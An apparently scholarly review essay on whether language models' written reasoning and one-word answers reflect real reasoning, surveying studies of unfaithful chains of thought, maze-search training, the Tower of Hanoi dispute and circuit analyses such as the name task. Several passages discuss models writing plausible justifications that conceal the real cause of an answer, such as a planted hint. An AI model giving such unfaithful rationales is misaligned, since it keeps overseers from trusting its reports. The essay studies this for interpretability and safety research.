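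Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without the artificial temptation of planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard tests. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. For instance, it might say "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. Models trained to write long reasoning did better but were not entirely faithful.

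These experiments show that a plausible argument may not be the one that led to the answer, but they don't show that the models failed to reason. A one-word answer never mentions a hint, so written reasoning that discloses it 39.7% of the time still gives a reader more information. But the remaining arguments point to the wrong cause, and a reader who believes them may be worse off than one who knows that the cause is unknown.

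### Steps that belong to another maze

If a model finds its answer by following the steps it writes, training it on irrelevant steps should do harm. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this by training networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before the path, the networks had to write out a search by a standard algorithm called A*. At each stage, A* explores the cell with the lowest value of

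f = steps taken so far + estimated steps left

where the estimate is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance. Because every move of the algorithm follows strict rules, a program can check the written search completely, which is impossible with ordinary English.

Some networks learned from 500,000 mazes with the correct search for each. Others learned from the same mazes and correct paths, but with searches taken from unrelated mazes. On new mazes of the kind they had trained on, the networks found a valid path this often, in percent:

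| Steps in the training data | Mazes without loops | Mazes that may have loops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | – |
| The correct search | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| A search of another maze | 83.3 | 89.1 |

The networks trained on wrong searches did at least as well as those trained on right ones, although none of their correct answers came with a valid search. Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised their accuracy on the mazes without loops to 99.5%, but their searches remained invalid. The network trained on correct searches of mazes with loops improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy after the same kind of further training, while the share of its correct answers that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

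A single error makes a search invalid. If searches have 700 operations and each operation is right 99.9% of the time, only about half of the searches will be valid. A drop in validity therefore doesn't mean that most of the steps were wrong. But the strictness of the test can't explain why networks succeeded when their searches were for a different maze.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the meaning readers see in intermediate tokens is not why those tokens help. The conclusion is convincing for these networks. When their output shows a tidy search followed by a correct path, the search did not produce the path, although a reader would naturally think it had.

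The implications for models that learn from relevant steps are less clear. The swapped searches contained no useful information about the maze, so training could only favour ways of finding the path that didn't depend on them. The experiment shows that a network can learn to ignore what its steps mean, but not that every network does. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the searches, accuracy fell and then rose as the share of swapped searches increased. They infer that consistent steps matter more than correct ones. Another possible explanation is that a network relies on the searches when most of them are right, so the wrong ones mislead it.

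### Where Llama-2 finds the next word

*Beyond Semantics* compares what networks write with what they answer, so it can't show whether a model draws on its earlier steps. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, looked for this inside Llama-2 7B, a model trained on ordinary text. They used puzzles about invented creatures, so that the model couldn't rely on facts from its training. In one puzzle, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus. Asked whether Max is bright, the model wrote:

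1. Max is a lempus.
2. Lempuses are tumpuses.
3. Max is a tumpus.
4. Tumpuses are bright.
5. Max is bright.

The first, second and fourth lines copy statements from the question, while the third and fifth are inferences. Dutta and colleagues located the attention heads that write each new word and traced where these heads get their information. For example, when the model has to finish "Max is a", the word "tumpus" already appears in both the question and the second line of the solution.

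They found several paths working in parallel. Some heads took the word from the question, some from the steps the model had just written, and some from the solved examples earlier in the prompt. The examples are an unreliable source because a creature with the same name could play a different part in them. Fewer heads used the examples as the solution went on. All the heads that wrote answers were in the second half of the network.

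The results give some support to both sides. The model also takes words directly from the question, so a line of text is not a complete record of what produced the next one. But the model does use its written steps, mainly where it has to combine them. The two inferences relied on heads that read the earlier steps, while the copied lines did not need those heads.

Dutta and colleagues reduced the model to a subset of its heads that still gave about 90% accuracy, but they did not disable the paths within this subset one at a time. Their work is therefore better evidence of where the information comes from than of how much the answer depends on each source. They also left out the feed-forward blocks and studied only one type of problem.

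### Hidden states, text or extra computation

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, a position paper, sets out three hypotheses about what mainly produces a model's answer to a problem with several steps:

- The latent hypothesis is that changing internal states carry the reasoning, and the text reports only part of it.
- The surface hypothesis is that the visible chain of thought carries it.
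- The compute hypothesis is that extra computation explains most of the benefit, whatever form it takes.

The surface, compute and latent hypotheses predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing and holds the others fixed. Under the surface hypothesis, changing the meaning of a written step should have the largest effect on the answer. Under the compute hypothesis, other ways of using the same amount of computation should work about as well as meaningful steps. Under the latent hypothesis, changing the internal states should alter the answer even when the text is missing or misleading.

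Wang argues that the latent hypothesis should be the default. Written reasoning often omits what influenced an answer. Before a model has finished writing an answer, probes can predict from its internal states whether the answer will be right. In other studies, researchers made models more accurate by adjusting a few internal features, without asking for a chain of thought. Wang gives less weight to evidence from probes alone.

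The paper also reports experiments on three models, with the cost of each method kept about equal. On four sets of ordinary test problems, the results were these:

| Problems | Most accurate type of method | Lead over the next best, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | Latent | 1.9 |
| Questions that need a written plan for retrieving documents | Surface | 2.3 |
| Harder maths that rewards a long search | Compute | 3.4 |
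| Programming | No clear winner | 0.6 |

For the first two sets, Wang also tested whether it was better to keep the relevant internal states and corrupt the text, or to keep the text and disable those states. Keeping the internal states was better by 4.9 points on school maths, and keeping the text was better by 1.9 points on the questions with a written plan.

The paper's title therefore overstates its findings. Wang presents the latent hypothesis as a default for ordinary problems and accepts that text matters more when visible steps are part of the solution. The leads are also small, and Wang alone chose the categories and the tests.

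A more basic difficulty is that a model's internal states and its text are not fully separate. Every written word comes from the internal states and can affect later words only through the internal states it produces. Damaging those states is therefore likely to harm the answer even if the written steps are essential. Similarly, someone doing long division on paper needs her brain for every line, even though the paper also matters.

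An ordinary language model also needs its written results when a problem takes more successive steps than the network has layers, as with the iteration head that Cabannes and colleagues found. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) gives similar evidence for multiplication. Cutting the written steps down to numbers and symbols had little effect on accuracy, so accuracy depended mostly on the intermediate results and not on the sentences around them.

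This is compatible with much of the evidence about unfaithful text. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens' role in carrying the state of a computation from one pass to the next from their meaning as text to a reader. The next pass may need a "64" in a chain of thought even if the sentence around it gives a misleading reason for writing it.

Written steps are better evidence than a single word when the model couldn't have found the answer without them. In a multiple-choice question with a planted hint, the model can adopt the hinted answer and justify it on other grounds. Inventing a justification is harder with a long list of swaps, because a wrong position in the middle will usually make the final position wrong as well. Wang cites safety research that similarly found harmful behaviour easier to detect in written reasoning when the behaviour required complex steps. An experimenter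 can also test whether the answer depends on the written steps by changing one written result and checking whether the later steps and the answer change to match.

### When a long answer measures transcription

Demanding more text can also make a model look worse at reasoning than it is. This was the main issue in a dispute over Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, who tested reasoning models on four puzzles. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, and put the others back on top of it. Each additional disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has

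2ⁿ − 1 moves

The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. At about ten tokens per move, the length grows quickly:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Shojaee and colleagues found that accuracy fell to nearly zero once a puzzle became large enough. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their token limit. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

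Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long list without error. If each token is independently right with probability p, all T tokens are right with probability pᵀ. For 10,000 tokens, this is about 37% when p is 0.9999 and less than 0.005% when p is 0.999. Some models also stopped early, and one wrote that it did so "to avoid making this too long".

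Lawsen therefore asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens. The full solution would not have fitted within the 64,000-token limit that Shojaee and colleagues used. Lawsen admits there were too few trials for firm statistics.

Another objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the crossing is impossible, yet the simulator marked every answer wrong. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) re-examined both puzzles and made the same criticism.

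In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs and removed the largest towers. They defend their main conclusion with evidence that token limits can't explain. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the limit, as Lawsen also acknowledges. With eight disks, the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255. Removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens didn't prevent the collapse. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle solved in 11 moves.

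River Crossing is the best evidence for Shojaee and colleagues' side, because its 11-move solution is easy to write out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this puzzle, although it solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had probably seen few examples of River Crossing in training. If so, familiarity may partly explain its success with small towers.

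A model may reproduce a program for the Tower of Hanoi from memory, just as it may reproduce "Austin" after "the capital of the state containing Dallas". The puzzle is a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues note that models have probably seen the code. The program shows whether a model can state the procedure, and the long list of moves shows whether it can carry the procedure out without a slip, but neither shows whether the model worked the procedure out itself.

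A question with a one-word answer could avoid part of the problem. An example is which disk moves on move 100 of the shortest solution to the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. You can find out by halving the move number until it is odd, then adding one to the number of halvings. Halving 100 gives 50 and then 25, so the answer is disk 3. A model might have memorised this rule too, but if it gave the wrong disk, the cause could not be a copying error in the first 99 moves.

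## What circuits found on one-word tasks show about reasoning

A question about a single disk is easy to grade, and it would also be easy to study how the model computes the answer. Most of the circuits researchers have described in detail come from tasks with equally short answers. People who argue that one-word answers can count as reasoning cite these circuits as evidence that models take steps they don't write down, so it matters why researchers chose such tasks and how far the findings apply to other tasks.

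### Why researchers study one-word answers

A one-word answer gives researchers a single score to trace, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A 200-word answer has a separate set of scores for every token, and many other wordings might have been just as good. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) required single-token answers in all 15 of their sets of test questions. They also ensured that different questions about the same text had different answers, so that one token would show which question the model had answered. They chose this design because such experiments are easy to measure and take little compute.

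Templates help because activation patching needs pairs of prompts that differ in a known way. Even with templates, researchers can choose the wrong comparison. Wang, Variengien and colleagues first disabled heads in GPT-2 small by replacing each head's output with its average over other sentences of the same kind. Disabling the heads that detect a repeated name seemed to have little effect, because the average still contained the information that a name was repeated, though not which one. They therefore later took the averages from sentences with three different names. With ordinary text, it would be much harder to tell what information an average still contains.

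The researchers also chose the task because they could guess the algorithm. A person can solve it in a few definite steps, and the researchers thought a model was more likely to have separate components for such steps than for a vague association between words. They also hoped that a single circuit would produce most of the behaviour.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues call this approach "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers study only the behaviours they can already see clearly and expect to be able to explain. They warn that the name task is probably unrepresentative, both of how hard it is to explain a model and of the behaviours people most want to understand.

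Published circuits can show that a model sometimes works in stages before it produces a word, but not how often, because of how cases are selected. If researchers published only the cases with a tidy series of stages, every published circuit would have stages, whether such cases made up a tenth of what the model does or nine tenths.

Even on a task this easy to study, the explanation is incomplete. One of the researchers later tested the name circuit with causal scrubbing, the replacement test that Brinkmann and colleagues used on their tree-climbing network. With the feed-forward blocks free to pass on any information, the model kept about half of its usual logit difference on average. When the test preserved only the direct connections between heads, the model kept 22%. The results varied widely from sentence to sentence.

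### Reasoning or retrieval

Researchers describe what the model does on the name task in very different terms. Zhang, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*, try to map the "thought process" of a fine-tuned GPT-2. They estimate how strongly each token influences the model at each layer and infer a series of reasoning steps from the changes. In their illustration, the model extracts the names, determines the action and links pronouns to people before identifying the recipient. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, include the name task among four tasks chosen partly to represent "various reasoning types". The 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* also treats the task as reasoning, and says the model removes the repeated names because they belong to the people performing the action.

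The illustration and the review both add a step in which the model works out who is acting, but the original circuit provides no evidence for that step. Calling the task reasoning makes it easy to assume that the model uses the action as a person would.

Variengien and Winsor call a family of similar tasks "retrieval". In one of their stories, Christopher works as a vet in Valencia, and the model must give the city, his name or his job, depending on the question. They represent the story as a small table of names and roles, and the question about the city as a database query for the name whose role is "city". Their tasks cover six domains, including translation, code and factual recall. They did not include the name task, although Variengien had helped to find its circuit.

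The name task only partly fits their format. A query could ask for the name whose role is "recipient", but the unfinished sentence about John and Mary doesn't state who receives the drink, so the model has to work that out before it can look anything up. The bAbI tasks divide in the same way. In task 1 a sentence pairs Mary with the office, whereas in task 2 no sentence pairs the football with a place. One reasonable rule is to call a task retrieval if the text states the pairing the question asks about, and inference if someone has to work it out.

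A problem can require arithmetic even when the word being tested requires only a lookup. One of Variengien and Winsor's prompts lists 50 blue, 10 red and 20 green pencils, followed by the question of how many are blue or green and the start of a written solution. The solution stops just before the number of green pencils, so the model only has to find "20" in the list.

### Putting one story's question to another story

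To find out how models answer the questions, Variengien and Winsor used a form of activation patching they call request-patching. In one example, the first prompt contains the story set in Valencia and a question about the city, and the second contains a story about Bob in Paris and a question about the main character's name. The experimenter saves the residual stream at the last position of the first prompt, at a chosen layer, and puts it into the same layer at the last position of the second. The model then runs its later layers, which can still use the earlier positions, where the story about Bob is held.

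With Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, the outcome depended on the layer. For the two example prompts, the results would look like this:

| Where the experimenter replaces the state | Answer | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | Bob | The second question about the second story |
| Layers 15 to 16 | Paris | The first question about the second story |
| After layer 27 | Valencia | The first question about the first story |

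In the middle row, the model answers with the location of Bob's story, although neither prompt asks for it. At that depth, the last position represents the question but not yet the answer, and later layers apply the question to whatever story is in the prompt. When the patch is made in the early layers, the model can still replace the patched state with a representation of the second question. In the late layers, the patched state already contains the answer "Valencia".

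Variengien and Winsor repeated the experiment with 18 models from four families, from GPT-2 small with 125 million parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion. They considered only the 106 pairs of model and task in which the model was normally right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of these, the probability that the patched model assigned to the answer in the middle row was at least 70% of what the model normally assigned to a right answer. Patching worked even when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the patched state seems to represent what the question means and not just its position or wording.

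This is a strong result by the earlier standard for hidden steps, because the model has an intermediate state and exchanging it changes the answer predictably. The model uses at least two stages, one that interprets the question and one that finds the answer, so it does more than react to nearby words even if the task is called retrieval.

The division is less clear at the level of single heads. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found heads that help to retrieve the city only when it has a particular name. Head 22.9, for example, contributes substantially for Cusco but not for the other cities. This complicates the use of Shea's criterion, which requires a procedure that applies to any contents. The model has such a procedure at the level of layers, but at the level of heads it has many partial ones that together cover the cities in the test. Invented city names would be a good way to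 test whether these partial procedures also cover new names.

In the same study, Variengien and Winsor tried directly to detect when a model reaches the right word by the wrong process. They inserted a distracting passage into the stories. For Pythia-12b, the passage was a Russian sentence, repeated seven times, stating that the story takes place in a certain city. The model then tended to name that city, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 15.5%. Patching in the question from one human-checked prompt raised accuracy back to 97.5%.

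Variengien and Winsor reasoned that if a model is really answering the question, swapping its state with that of the checked prompt should not change the answer to either prompt. If either answer changes, the model probably reached its original answer another way. This test flagged 94% of the prompts when the Russian passage named a wrong city, and 21% of the prompts with a harmless distraction. When the passage named the right city, so that the story and the distraction led to the same word, the test flagged only 36%. Variengien and Winsor can't say whether the test fails when both sources agree or the model works differently then. These are the cases that matter for judging whether a right answer came from reasoning, and the result is uncertain even with a method that looks inside the model.

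### What each label predicts

The finding about GPT-2 small can be described as retrieval, where the model finds the name that occurs only once and copies it, or as reasoning, where it rules out John and concludes that the answer is Mary. Both descriptions predict the same answer on the standard sentences, but they can predict different answers on a new task. A model that retrieves the unrepeated name should give it whether or not the text supports it, while a model that draws conclusions should give it only when it follows from the text.

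Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, describe sentences that can distinguish these. They imagine a model with only two circuits, the name circuit and an induction circuit. When a word is repeated, an induction circuit continues with whatever followed it before. The name circuit would pick the name that occurs once, and the induction circuit would add the words that came after that name.

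| Prompt, followed by "Therefore," | What the two circuits would produce | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. Ann did not have lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | No |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | No |

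Chan and colleagues then tested 13 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 7,600 valid prompts with "if" and 7,600 matching invalid ones. Most of the models produced the predicted sentence for most prompts of each kind. A few did so less often on the invalid prompts, but in their answers the researchers found slips such as "Sam makes dinner" or "Ann had dinner" and no sign that the models had detected the fallacy.

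This is what the retrieval description predicts. A procedure that treats "Ann had lunch" and "Sam made dinner" alike as second premises works with any names, but it isn't sensitive to what "if" means. Chan and colleagues didn't look inside the models, so the experiment shows that the models' answers fit the two circuits, not that the circuits produced them. The prompts with "either … or" would have tested elimination more closely, but Chan and colleagues report no results for them.

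### Is a base model trying to answer?

Chan and colleagues argue, more radically, that the invalid answers aren't even errors of reasoning, because a base model isn't trained to give correct answers, only to produce the most plausible continuation of a text. They compare the model to a program trained to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. If someone used the program's outputs to guess patients' gender and the guesses were worse for older patients, this would not reveal a bias in gender prediction, because the program was never meant to predict gender.

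Chan and colleagues think better training texts don't remove the difficulty. A good textbook may print a wrong answer on purpose and then explain the mistake, so a base model given a multiple-choice question may answer "C" and then explain why C is wrong. A researcher who reads only the first token would record a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend testing models further trained to follow instructions, because that training makes correct answers part of the goal. They also warn against assuming that findings about base models carry over to these models.

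The warning is sound where researchers use a base model's failures to show that it lacks an ability, but it has less force against circuit research. Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small comes to prefer one name to another, and they could trace that preference whether or not the model was attempting anything. Comparing only the two names also avoids one problem that Chan and colleagues raise, because a continuation such as "the" does not count as a wrong answer.

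When a model trained to produce plausible text reaches a correct conclusion, that need not be a coincidence. Inferring from the training alone that it is a coincidence comes close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. Working out what follows helps a model predict the next line of a valid proof. Even to continue a textbook's deliberate mistake with a good explanation, the model needs some way of telling that the answer is wrong. On most accounts of reasoning as a process, a procedure can also count as inference even if the system running it doesn't aim to be correct.

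Some evidence also suggests that mechanisms survive further training. Variengien and Winsor included base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon, and request-patching seemed to work over the same range of layers in both. The result covers only retrieval questions in one family of models, so it doesn't refute Chan and colleagues' warning, but it suggests that researchers can test case by case whether a mechanism survives. The objection about base models doesn't apply to the swap of Texas for California, which was done in a commercial model.

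Chan and colleagues would have a stronger case if they had given the same 15,200 prompts to instruction-tuned models. If those models had not concluded that Ann had lunch, the difference would have shown how much the further training changes. They did not make that comparison, so the fallacy might be just as common in the models they recommend.

### The same heads in another task

If a circuit performs a general procedure, the model should reuse parts of it in other tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested this in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. They compared the name task with one in which the prompt lists several coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. The model gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. When the researchers adjusted four heads so that the circuit behaved more as it does in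 the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The overlap is more than a coincidence, since the adjustment was based on one task and repaired the other. It also makes the labels "retrieval" and "reasoning" look less important. Finding the colour of a listed object is retrieval by Variengien and Winsor's definition, yet it shares most of its heads with a task that other researchers call reasoning. The heads seem to provide operations that can serve either one, such as copying a word or steering attention away from a candidate.

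### Other sizes, other stages of training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, asked whether a circuit stays the same during training and across model sizes. They used the Pythia models, which were trained on 300 billion tokens and are available with 154 training snapshots each. They traced the name circuit in the finished 160-million-parameter model, then measured how much its main connections mattered in earlier snapshots and in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

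For each connection, they compared two effects:

share explained = effect of disabling the heads in question / effect of disabling every head that could affect the same receiver

For example, if disabling the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers lowered the logit difference by 2, and disabling all earlier heads' influence on them lowered it by 2.5, the share would be 80%. Once the circuit had formed, the shares were fairly stable and generally above 50%. They were above 70% for the heads that write the answer.

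The individual heads in the circuit changed during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 4.6 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept answering as before. A claim such as "head 4.6 copies the name" may therefore be true of only one snapshot, while "some heads copy the name that others have left over" stays true for much longer. If there is reasoning in the circuit, it must lie in this arrangement of roles rather than in any particular head.

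The arrangement also varies a little between models. The smallest Pythia model that learned the task doesn't use duplicate-token heads, though larger ones do. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the right name, while the corresponding heads in Pythia help by lowering the score of the wrong one. Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied simple tasks in a single family of models, and that harder tasks may allow many different algorithms. The method can also change with the architecture. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a Mamba model with 370 million parameters solves the name task by shifting names forward one position, with the important computation in its 39th layer.

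### From templates to natural text

A description that fits the templates may not fit ordinary writing. Tigges and colleagues had described head 2.6 in Pythia's name circuit as a previous-token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked that head on 150 passages from a large collection of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

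The label may still be right for the sentences about names, but anyone who reads it as a general description of the head would be wrong more often than not. The same caution applies to the whole circuit, because Wang, Variengien and colleagues sought to explain the model's behaviour on only one kind of sentence. To claim that GPT-2 small eliminates candidates when it reads a novel, researchers would have to find the same computation there.

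A circuit for "Mary" explains one forward pass, but a long solution takes hundreds, and each may use different attention heads. Even a circuit for every pass would not by itself explain why the model chose one approach over another at the start.

### A benchmark built on short answers

The name task is now also a benchmark for the methods themselves. Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare methods for finding circuits and methods for finding the part of a model that represents a given variable. Its four tasks, all with short answers, are the name task, addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. A hidden part of the test contains names and objects that are not in the public part, so that a method can't do well merely by fitting the public examples.

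MIB scores a circuit C by how much of the behaviour of the full model N it recovers:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. An f of 1 means the circuit does as well as the model. Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits of ten different sizes and derive two measures from it. One improves as the circuits perform better, and the other worsens as f moves away from 1 in either direction.

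The choice of measure matters when a circuit outperforms its model. On Nainani and colleagues' sentences with three mentions of Mary, the original circuit's logit difference was about 2.6 times GPT-2 small's, so f is about 2.6 if we take m(∅) to be 0. This would raise the circuit's score on the first measure but count as an error of 1.6 on the second. The second is better for studying how the model reasons, because a circuit that does well where the model does poorly doesn't explain the model's poor performance.

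MIB also provides a reason not to read scores on the name task as a measure of reasoning. When Mueller and colleagues let models write freely, these were some of the shares they got right, in percent:

| Model | Names | Addition | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99 | 30 | 58 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 69 | 95 | 79 |

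The largest model scores highest on addition and science but lowest on names, probably because it continues some of the name sentences with another acceptable word, as GPT-2 small tends to do after "the keys". That is more likely than the largest model being the worst at eliminating candidates.

In MIB, the methods that did best at finding circuits either estimated the importance of all connections at once or learned which ones to keep. Sparse autoencoders, whose features researchers often treat as a model's concepts, did no better than ordinary neurons at locating variables. These rankings are useful for studying short answers, but they don't show which method would work best on a long argument.

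### Agents that know the published answer

Researchers have begun to delegate circuit analysis to language models, which raises the question of whether right answers show real reasoning in this work too. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, including those for names and coloured objects, and let it run experiments to find out what each component does. Another model compared its explanations with those of the human researchers. The agent did well, though not perfectly.

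They then asked Claude what it knew about the name circuit, without running any experiments. It recited the classes of heads and gave their numbers. Its list of S-inhibition heads matched the published one exactly. Its list of duplicate-token heads included the three that Wang, Variengien and colleagues name, plus two others. During the experiments, the agent had never mentioned that it recognised the task.

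Haklay and colleagues mixed randomly shuffled results into the experimental results to test whether the agent was analyzing the data or reciting explanations from memory. If it was only reciting, the shuffled results should have little effect on its explanations. The explanations changed little with up to 70% shuffled results but became much worse beyond that, so memory can't account for everything. The small effect of moderate noise could mean that the agent relied on memory or that it could still see the pattern.

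The episode also makes the name task a weaker test of new models. A model that can describe the circuit from memory was almost certainly trained on the sentence about Mary, John and the store, together with its answer, so completing that sentence correctly is hardly any evidence of elimination. Unfamiliar names, as in MIB's hidden test, help, but a model may also have learned the pattern of the sentence.

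### Bizarre problems and ordinary ones

A more general objection is that artificial problems are too strange to teach us anything about normal ones. Davis (2024) raises it in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* against a paper by Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu. They trained a modified GPT-2 from scratch on generated maths problems with written solutions and drew broad conclusions about how language models solve school maths.

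The experiment's problems ask about quantities such as the number of "each Film Studio's Messenger Backpack". Every sentence follows the same narrow pattern, and the numbers wrap round after 22, so that 17 + 13 = 7. Davis observes that in this arithmetic, seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies in total. Ordinary word problems are different in kind. In one of his examples, a farmer milks her cows twice a day and sells some of the milk. The reader has to know that selling milk leaves her with less of it, and that "twice" isn't a number to multiply by. Davis concludes that the experiment provides no evidence about how any system handles natural word problems. He adds that a network trained only on the experiment's text isn't a language model.

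The same criticism can be made of some experiments on one-word answers. The network that Lin and colleagues trained did the same kind of arithmetic, and Brinkmann and colleagues' network was trained only on trees. The criticism applies less to the name task, because its sentences are plain English, if sometimes silly, and GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text long before anyone tested it on the templates. But the task still leaves out common sense, the omission Davis objects to most, since picking the unrepeated name doesn't require understanding how giving and receiving work.

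Davis allows that if such a network can do something, a language model might be able to do it too. Brinkmann and colleagues need only that to refute the claim that no transformer can take several dependent steps in one pass. But the objection succeeds against inferring what chatbots usually do on familiar problems from what a network can do on strange ones.

He also accepts the paper's finding that the network almost always writes the shortest solution. He argues that it couldn't do this reliably unless it had computed the entire solution before it began to write. Here a severe critic of synthetic tests infers hidden computation from output, and his inference is mostly right. To leave out every unnecessary quantity, the network must determine in advance which ones it will need, but it can compute their values as it writes. In this case, the choice and order of the written steps show planning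 that the final number alone would not have shown.

### Studying the written steps

Some researchers avoid the limits of one-word tasks by studying long answers directly. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures how much each sentence in a chain of thought affects the final answer. The researchers cut the text off just before a sentence, let the model write many new continuations, and compare the answers with those it reaches when the sentence is left in. If a model gets 90 of 100 continuations right with the sentence "Let's try counting the cases that fail" but only 40 when it writes something different at that point, the sentence matters a great deal, even though it contains no calculation. The researchers also examine which earlier sentences the attention heads draw on, and block attention to individual sentences to see what changes later. Sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step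 tended to matter more than those that carry out a computation.

This addresses how a model's choice of approach shapes the hundreds of tokens that follow, which the name circuit can't address. It also applies to the kind of problem people give to reasoning models.

But a sentence can affect the answer without truthfully reporting how the model reached it. In the experiments with planted hints, an argument for the hinted option might well make the model more likely to choose it, even though the model wrote the argument because of the hint. The method also treats the production of each sentence as a single event, so it can show that "Let's try counting the cases that fail" was decisive, but not what led the model to write it. And if a model has settled on its answer before it starts to write, replacing any one sentence may change very little. The researcher would then learn that the text was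 not responsible for the answer, but still wouldn't know what produced it.

An answer like "Mary" or "kitchen" has no sentences to replace, so the intermediate results can only be in the activations. For longer answers, researchers could use resampling to find where a solution changed direction, then use patching to trace the token that changed it. As in the one-word tasks, that token would be a single word with a score that researchers can decompose.
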